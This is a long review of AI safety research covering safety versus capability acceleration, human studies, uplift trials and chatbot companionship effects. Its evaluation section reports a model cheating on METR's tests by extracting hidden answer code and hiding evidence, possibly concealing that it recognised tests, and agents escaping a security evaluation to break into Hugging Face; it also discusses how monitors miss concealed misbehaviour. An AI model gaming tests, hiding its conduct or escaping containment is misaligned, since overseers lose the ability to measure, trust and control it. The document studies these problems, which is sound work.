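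Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to the argument that safety researchers need the newest models. They say that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that others will advance capability anyway. Their response is reasonable while capability research is well funded, but it would be weaker if the whole field slowed down.

A method that only improves safety may also never reach users, since companies have less reason to adopt it than one that improves their products as well. The criterion is a good way to measure what a method adds to safety but a worse way to decide what to fund, because a modest safety gain in a widely used method can prevent more harm than a large gain in a method nobody uses.

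### Safer models and more harm

A model can become safer per task while the total harm from AI rises. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as the product of the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Better models reduce some hazards, but people trust them with more work, which increases exposure.

Suppose an assistant does a million tasks a month and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, which is 1,000 serious mistakes a month. Its successor makes one in every 10,000 tasks, but people give it 50 million tasks a month, so it makes 5,000. The successor is ten times safer per task, but the total number of serious mistakes is five times higher.

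Reported incidents have risen. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, had 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. The OECD, which automatically collects incidents from news in several languages, counted 435 in January 2026.

Stanford HAI notes that the first database relies on human editors and leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Its totals also change as editors add older incidents. Neither database divides incidents by the amount of AI use, so if use grew by more than 55 percent in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

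In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. But among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent.

The role of capability is easier to see in individual cases than in the totals. In 2025, fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a private relationship with him, and more realistic video makes that kind of fraud easier. The same year, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after its developer relaxed its safety filters. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have prevented that, because the developer had chosen looser limits.

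### A model that cheated on its test

To know whether a model is safe, evaluators need to know what it can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, could not get a reliable answer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*. It gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

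| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. The inference is reasonable but would be least reliable for a model that broke with the trend, which is the case evaluators most need to catch. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

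METR found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch its model cheating and hiding evidence, it would probably also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

A drop in detected misbehaviour can mean that a new model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. If a model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 percent of the cases, its developer sees 80. If the next model misbehaves 20 times and the detection rate stays the same, the developer sees 16. But the developer would also see 16 if the new model misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught only 16 percent. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know the detection rate, which they can estimate by planting faults and checking how many the monitors find.

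The same ambiguity arises with models that recognise tests, a problem Bengio and colleagues had already raised in the *International AI Safety Report*. Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. METR saw the model reason about its test environment a good deal, which counts against the first explanation.

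Greater capability can also make an existing fault more dangerous. In July 2026, agents built partly on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from an OpenAI security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A weaker model with the same tendency to break rules would probably have failed to escape.

There is also evidence of improvement. In Gray Swan's tests of December 2026, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1 percent of runs. Gray Swan and METR use different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how large the improvement is, and METR's warning about evasion also applies here. Still, the improvement suggests that developers have made some progress against cheating.

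A lack of knowledge about models doesn't make a catastrophe likely today. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. On this evidence, models' capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to measure them, even though some of the models' behaviour is improving.

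### Whether AI can speed up safety research equally

If AI systems can do research, they can do safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes this argument for building an automated researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Amodei has argued that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

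How long it takes to make a model safe depends heavily on whether AI can speed up safety research. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety researchers must cut the danger from the final model about 57-fold to meet a strict limit on risk. This takes at least 17 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. If AI doubled the productivity of safety research, it would take between eight and nine months. But the main scenario assumes that as models improve, capability research becomes ten times as fast for the same computing power, while safety research gains nothing.

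Which assumption is closer to the truth could depend on how researchers check their results. Suppose a capability project takes nine weeks of building and running experiments and one week of checking, while a safety project takes five weeks of each. If AI makes building and running experiments ten times faster but does not speed up checking, the capability project takes 1.9 weeks and the safety project 5.5. Capability research is then 5.3 times as fast as before, and safety research 1.8 times. In Carlsmith's model, if a developer's safety range had been rising by 16 points a year and its frontier by 14, the safety range would now rise by 29 points a year and the frontier by 74.

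AI would speed up safety and capability research equally only if people could check safety results about as quickly and reliably as capability results. They already can for some safety work. A researcher can confirm a reported fault by reproducing it, so AI should be good at finding faults. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful prompt-injection attacks 84 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for human testers, and that the company used those attacks in training.

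A claim that a model has no serious faults left is much harder to check than a claim about its capability. An AI that cheats makes checking even harder, because faked evidence of honesty, such as an inflated safety score, can go unnoticed for much longer than a faked capability result.

Capability research has its own bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. Capability and safety research both require someone to choose what to work on. Safety researchers could also make more of their problems checkable, for example by hiding a known flaw in a model and testing whether an automated researcher finds it.

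### What the November measurements cover

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided the best outside evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On these estimates, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

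The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check its conclusion that none was in sight.

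The doubling is a finding about capability, estimated from benchmark scores, mostly for tasks with clear answers. No comparable index exists for safety. The finding fits the view that AI helps most where results are easy to check, but testing that view would also require a measure of safety progress.

OpenAI's November results are more useful on this point because they are broken down by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for running models efficiently. If success varies threefold within one company's research, there is little reason to assume that capability and safety research will speed up equally.

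The high score for checking training runs is mildly encouraging for safety, since safety teams also need to monitor large amounts of activity. But safety teams may also need to detect deliberately concealed behaviour, which is harder than spotting a stalled training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures research output by lines of code, numbers of experiments and a capability index. More experiments could mean more safety research, more capability research or both.

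Faster work is also not always more valuable. In a survey of how people use AI, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, partly because people may take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. In safety research, those tasks could easily be additional automated tests of models, which the field already produces in large numbers. AI can do much less to shorten research that depends on how people change over time, since a study of how six months of chatbot use affects people still takes six months.

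## Why few safety studies involve people

Studies with people make up about 1 percent of the safety papers that Silva counted. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that, on average, researchers in every area wanted to do more research with people than they were doing, so the low share is not explained by researchers seeing little use for such studies.

### What researchers think of studying people

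Bo and colleagues recruited participants mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, contacting attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position. They found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93 participants, 32 did technical work such as training and testing models, 26 did sociotechnical work such as psychology or human-computer interaction, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on philosophy and ethics. Seventeen also gave interviews.

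The interviewees broadly agreed that evidence from people is valuable and scarce. One policy manager said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Several technical researchers criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single score. The survey answers are weaker evidence of demand, because respondents were asked how useful such methods would be, not what they would give up to make room for them.

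Respondents also rated ways of studying four risks: loss of programming skills, loss of minority languages, biased decisions and human extinction. For a serious present harm such as biased decisions, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and 0.33 points smaller for future harms than for present ones. By these estimates, technical researchers still favoured methods involving people by 0.42 points for biased decisions, but by only 0.09 points for human extinction.

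The respondents attended a conference on safe and ethical AI and volunteered for a survey about human research, so they probably favour such research more than most. Only seven worked in industry. Bo and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suspect that the divide between disciplines is wider than the survey shows, since the strongest sceptics are probably missing. The same bias exaggerates the general agreement about the value of human studies.

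### Time, money and participants

The survey asked how much various barriers had hindered respondents' research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | All researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Unsure how to run such a study | 1.6 | 1.9 |
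| Prefer existing datasets | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Prefer to leave it to other disciplines | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts that the method fits the question | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about robustness or usefulness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Ethics rules | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first obstacle is time, because the stages of a study with people can't overlap much. The researcher writes a plan, waits for an ethics board to approve it, recruits and screens participants, runs the sessions, waits for any follow-up, and then analyses the results. A badly worded question can force the researcher to start again with new participants, whereas someone who finds a mistake in a benchmark can fix the code and rerun it the same day.

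If a study with people needs two months for approval, two for recruitment, six for follow-up and two for analysis, it takes a year. In that time, a colleague who needs four months for a benchmark paper can finish three. One interviewee knew a researcher who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks for this reason.

Worries about careers and publication came last in the survey, which is some evidence against the view that academic rewards keep researchers away from human studies. But career pressure is hard to separate from lack of time. A student who needs three papers to get a job may well say they have no time for human studies.

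Research costs vary widely. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 neuroscience study after losing a grant. Most human studies can cost far less than that. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested AI explanations on 1,626 online workers in sessions of about 15 minutes. At the average payments they report, the participants in the main experiment would have cost about $7,000, before fees and salaries.

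Online workers suit short tasks that need no expertise, but the participants who are easiest to recruit are often the least like the people a safety researcher is worried about. Doctors and patients are harder to reach. One interviewee, who needed participants with very specific qualifications, had to recruit several times because scammers kept applying. Another estimated that fieldwork with a partner organisation can take ten times as long and still produce a smaller study.

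Ethics rules hindered technical researchers more than sociotechnical ones, who rated this obstacle only 0.7. University researchers can apply to an ethics board, but companies and non-profits often don't have one, so some of their researchers avoid human studies or leave them to universities. One non-profit funds student fellowships partly for this reason. Interviewees cited Facebook's 2014 experiment on whether emotions spread through its network as an example of an ethical failure.

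### Supervisors and doubts about quality

Junior researchers depend on their supervisors for funding, introductions and approval of their projects. A supervisor who has never run a human study can't easily teach a student to run one, and may not see why the student should. One doctoral student said their supervisor only wanted better benchmark results. The student planned to slip in questions about people and make the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee, a woman in a theoretical research group, feared that colleagues would take her less seriously if she did human studies.

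The next generation of researchers then lacks training too. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to run a human study at 1.9, and sociotechnical researchers rated it at 0.9. Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines, although such collaboration is the easiest way to make up for missing training.

Some of the resistance is a reasonable response to poor studies. One interviewee called existing trials of people working with AI badly designed and poorly controlled, and another objected to the way experiments measure trust. Technical researchers were often less familiar with interviews and other qualitative methods, and one thought these might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher replied that careful work with ten people can still teach you a lot.

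A similar disagreement exists over *uplift studies*, which compare what people achieve with an AI model and with conventional tools. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for such studies. It recommended describing in detail how AI changes what people do. That is a sensible way to find out how a harm might arise, but a regulator deciding whether to block a model would also want to know how large the effect is, and a handful of volunteers is too few to measure that.

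### When the model changes before the study ends

A slow study may describe a model that few people still use. In medicine, developers replace models every six to nine months, while randomised trials take one to two years, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026). Among the studies that named a model, the median randomised trial tested one released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review.

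Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute trials' lag behind current models more to the choice of model than to the length of the research. They found that 62 percent of trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research. But that comparison includes only 22 trials, and it may hide some of the delay because it excludes trials whose model family was discontinued during the research. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, for example, chose a model that was current at the time. The paper suggests designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model, which would help whether the lag comes from the choice of model or the length of the research.

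Evaluations without participants go out of date as well. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 evaluations of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old at publication. Of the evaluations published in 2026, 97 percent appeared after the developer had released a successor to the model tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) found that the median evaluation paper tested models well behind the best available at the time.

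When journals began processing the papers, the median model was 315 days old in evaluations judged by people and 261 days old in automated ones. This difference could be due to chance, since Gabashvili could identify only 60 evaluations judged by people. In these, people mostly judged a model's answers, which is much quicker than following users for months. Using human judges therefore seems to add little delay, but we can infer little from these figures about long studies of users.

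How much the delay matters depends on what a study is about. A measurement of one model's error rate is out of date when the model changes, but findings about how people respond to confident or persuasive answers, such as those from research on explanations, may last much longer.

### The precedent of explainable AI

Early experiments seemed to confirm the assumption behind explainable AI, that people decide better when they can see a system's reasons.

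Bansal and colleagues noticed that those experiments were flawed because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with the AI's help 75 percent. Any explanation that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them recognize when the AI was wrong.

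Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent. Accuracy was 89 percent for people who saw the recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent for those who also saw an explanation.

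Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's choice helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

Asking people whether they like a safety feature is a poor substitute for measuring how it affects their decisions. On the law school questions, 63 percent of participants who saw one kind of explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

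Researchers in explainable AI built their methods largely without testing them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7 percent). The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search of titles and abstracts included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common term. An earlier review of 300 papers at leading conferences found that one in five tested their methods with users. Even at that rate, most researchers did not check whether their explanations helped anyone.

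Language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, have brought back much the same problem seen with older technology in 2020. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Seeing the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

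*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites conflicting results on the effects of explanations, including evidence that explaining a model's uncertainty may reduce overreliance. Designers couldn't tell which explanations would help without testing them on people. Developers have the same problem with safety measures such as adding warnings or training a model to sound less certain.

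### Deskilling and addiction

Some harms occur only in people, so no test of a model alone can detect them. One is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, such as a programmer forgetting how to find errors without an assistant. To measure it, researchers have to test people without the AI after they have used it for some time.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched roughly 18,000 conference papers from 2025 and found only ten about harms to thinking or mental health. Across all the papers they searched, from 2022 onwards, they found only two on addiction and none on deskilling. They couldn't check the keyword matches by hand, so they may have missed some. They also cite relevant work published elsewhere, including a study in a medical journal of doctors who became worse at colonoscopies after regularly using AI. A safety researcher who reads only the main AI conferences could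 easily miss this work.

The neglect doesn't seem to come from a belief that these harms are far off. Bo and colleagues' respondents thought present risks such as skill loss were much more likely than human extinction to have already begun, although they rated skill loss as less serious than extinction.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, based on their own judgement. A violent answer is easier to recognise in a transcript than dependence, which develops over many conversations. Regulations already cover hate speech and illegal content, so companies have to deal with those first. Companies lose business if an assistant encourages people to use it less. Academic researchers, who often build on the companies' models, tend to follow the companies' priorities.

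Much of the existing evidence on deskilling and addiction is also weak. Most studies survey people once and rely on self-reports. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than others, a single survey can't show whether chatbots made them lonely or lonely people turned to chatbots. Researchers need longer studies to distinguish the two, and those are the studies they have the least time and money to run.

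### Simulated users

Having a language model play the user is an appealing way around all these barriers. Simulated users need no recruitment or payment, and a developer can test every new version of a product on thousands of them overnight. In earlier research, models given people's demographic details or interviews reproduced some survey answers and experimental results, which gives some grounds for optimism.

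Language models do not fully reproduce how people deal with an AI system. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same customer-service test. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once and rarely became frustrated, so the AI agents serving them succeeded more often than with people. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best model scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

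*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A company that relied on such simulations could miss problems affecting users whom, according to Silva, safety research already neglects.

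In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave language models a decision central to overreliance that people had made in an earlier experiment. The people had seen the start of an AI's answer, worded confidently or hesitantly, and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on the AI.

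| Subject and wording | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, confident | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Mathematics, hesitant | 15% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Law, confident | 83% | 8% | 26% | 86% |
| Law, hesitant | 7% | 0% | 0% | 69% |

Two of the models relied on confident answers far less often than people did, and the third relied on answers even when the wording should have discouraged reliance. All three models are small, but the best of the larger models Wang and Hu tested was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

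A simulation could still be useful if it ranked situations correctly, since researchers could then test only the most worrying ones on people. One larger model's ranking matched the human one quite well, with a correlation of 0.87. But most of that agreement probably came from the unsurprising fact that people trust confident wording more. All three larger models predicted differences between subjects less accurately than an assumption of no difference did.

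*Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) recommends simulated users for early design decisions, but not as a replacement for human studies. This seems right for problems such as confusing instructions, where a mistaken simulation wastes a little time. Relying on simulation is much riskier for interaction harms. A simulated user has no skills to lose and can't become lonely, so at best it can predict such effects from existing evidence about people, and little such evidence exists.

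### Risks that researchers can't test on people

Some experiments would be wrong to run, such as trying to make volunteers addicted to a chatbot or helping novices make a dangerous virus. Researchers can instead study people who already use chatbots heavily, or replace the virus with a harmless one, but the results are less conclusive. Researchers have no equivalent of a patient trial for studying a loss of control over powerful AI.

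A safety researcher could also reasonably argue that catastrophe deserves priority. Even slightly reducing a risk to everyone alive may be worth more than preventing a widespread loss of programming skills. This argument may explain why some researchers choose technical work. It explains the whole field less convincingly, because very few of the safety papers in Silva's count deal directly with dangers such as scheming or biological weapons.

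Preventing a catastrophe may also depend on how people behave. Many plans for controlling AI agents rely on a person to approve the agents' actions or review their reasoning. If reading an agent's reasoning makes people accept its wrong answers along with its right ones, that person is a weaker safeguard than the planners assume. Researchers can test this safely by planting harmless errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

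Bo and colleagues don't want every safety researcher to study people, and they warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to make a study look well grounded without designing it to answer its question. Some explainable AI research already fits that description. Of the 128 papers with human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part, many recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots or doctors, and some only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable. If conferences required human studies, they would probably get more papers like these, because a short questionnaire for students is the quickest way to comply.

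## What tests with people measure that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks score a chatbot's answers, so they can't measure how much harm follows from them. A chatbot that answers hard questions about viruses may be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, while thousands of answers that each look harmless may still leave a user lonelier. Researchers have tried to measure these effects with uplift studies and with trials that follow ordinary users for weeks.

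### What a model adds

Vaccaro and colleagues define *harmful capability uplift* as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, beyond what conventional tools such as search engines already provide. Written as a subtraction:

uplift = result with the model − result with conventional tools

They recommend the ratio U = HAI ÷ H, where HAI is how well people do with the model and H is how well they do without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

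The difference and the ratio can give different impressions of the same danger. If a model raises beginners' success at a task from 5 to 10 percent, and experts' from 40 to 80 percent, the ratio is 2 for both groups, but the model adds 50 successes for every 1,000 beginners who try and 400 for every 1,000 experts. The ratio is convenient for comparing tasks scored on different scales, but the difference is a better guide to how much extra harm to expect, once someone has estimated how many people would try.

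If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. But the rule is unreliable in small trials. If the true success rate without the model is 5 percent, a control group of eight people, the size Anthropic used in one study, will contain no successes about two times in three (0.95 to the power of 8 is 0.66). The ratio will then be infinite if even one person with the model succeeds.

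### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to test whether a model could help amateurs break into computer networks. They recruit people with no security training and randomly divide them into two groups. The control group gets a search engine and ordinary documentation, since real attackers have those too. The other group gets the same tools plus the model. Everyone has two weeks to break into a practice network, and the researchers record who retrieves a hidden file. The model also attempts the task alone.

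Suppose 10 percent of the control group succeed, 30 percent of the people using the model succeed, and the model succeeds in 25 percent of its attempts alone. The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 3. Vaccaro and colleagues measure the person's contribution by dividing the combined result by the better of the two separate results. Here that is 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2, so the people added fairly little to what the model could do alone. As agents get better at long computer tasks, the model's solo attempts may become the most informative part of a trial like this one, although laboratory work still requires a person to carry it out.

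The practice network is a *proxy task*, a safe substitute for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on characteristics such as complexity and required expertise, calculating how similar the proxy is to the dangerous task, and checking that results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks. In the main text they suggest that a proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6 percent. Nobody can ethically run the most important check, which would use the dangerous task itself.

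Earlier uplift studies were mostly small or poorly documented. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine evaluations, four of which lacked participant counts. Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also varied between studies of people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. One study found a statistically significant uplift ratio of 2.1, and a later one found a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant.

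### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that simulated the steps of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers turned off so that they could see what the models were able to do without filtering. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

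The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Group | People | Completed the core tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 76 | 5 | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 77 | 4 | 5.2% |

The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant. The interval is wide because few people finished. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the ratio would have been 1.23.

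Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent learned to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

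Models of that period already outperformed experts on some written tests of biological knowledge. They gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. Beginners may not have known enough to notice such mistakes or to ask a better question. Participants with and without the models both rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, those with the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

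The trial is weak evidence about models released since. Participants used Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and similar models, which are several generations old. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire the materials, so a real attempt could be harder.

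### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

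The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, at 80 percent. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, the squared term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 430 people per group, or 860 in all.

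Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95 percent power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Moving from 80 to 95 percent power raises the z-value for power in the sample-size formula from 0.84 to 1.64.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 432 | 715 |
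| 5% | 25% | 5 | 47 | 77 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 20 | 33 |

(The formula is only approximate for groups as small as those in the last row.)

The trial by Hong and colleagues was therefore about the right size to detect a fivefold increase from 5 percent, but much too small to detect a doubling. The upper end of its interval is 2.62, which is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners five times as likely to finish under those conditions, though the models could still have doubled their chances.

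A null result is useful only if it rules out effects large enough to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying and then check whether the data exclude it. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of concern. Hong and colleagues' main result would pass with that limit but fail with a limit of 2. For a weapon that could kill millions of people, even a doubling seems worth knowing about, but detecting one at 95 percent power takes about nine times as many participants as detecting a ratio of 5.

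Those participants are expensive. The people in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would cost about $450,000. A trial with 430 people per group would cost about $2.5 million in wages and need much more laboratory space.

Researchers can save money by choosing an easier task. The last row of the table has the same ratio as the first but requires only 20 people per group. But success at an easy task may reveal little about the step that stops most would-be attackers. Recording how far each participant gets is a better compromise, because even people who don't finish the task provide information.

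Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running trials with people only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. A prediction formula would have to be based on past trials, and very few good ones exist. It would also have to predict results for models stronger than any in those trials, where it is least reliable. For now, the laboratory trial is a reason not to assume that a model with high benchmark scores will give people useful help.

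### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Uplift trials test whether people can cause harm with a model's help. Interaction harms, by contrast, can arise when the user wants only company or advice. Ordinary tests miss these harms partly because they judge single answers. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, first published in 2024 and since revised, points out that these tests also assume everyone uses a model in the same way.

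The paper's method starts with a scenario. Suppose a developer worries that people in distress will confide in a chatbot and put off seeing a doctor. The researchers specify who the users are and what they want from the conversation, then write down the suspected chain of causes. For example, warm replies may make people feel understood, and people who feel understood may stop looking for help elsewhere. The researchers use each link to decide what to measure. They could vary the warmth of the replies, ask users how understood they feel, and later record whether they made a doctor's appointment.

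Researchers must still choose how to involve people. Chat logs show real behaviour on an enormous scale, but they can't prove on their own that a chatbot caused a change in users. Experiments can prove this, but they cost more. Simulated users are flawed, but they are an option when a trial would be too risky for volunteers.

Trials with people can eventually make automated tests more useful. If experiments show that a certain kind of reply changes what people do, developers can test each new model by counting such replies. They would still need to repeat the experiment occasionally, since a new model might produce the same effect in a way the count misses.

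### Month-long trials of companionship

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

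After accounting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. These advantages faded among heavier users. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

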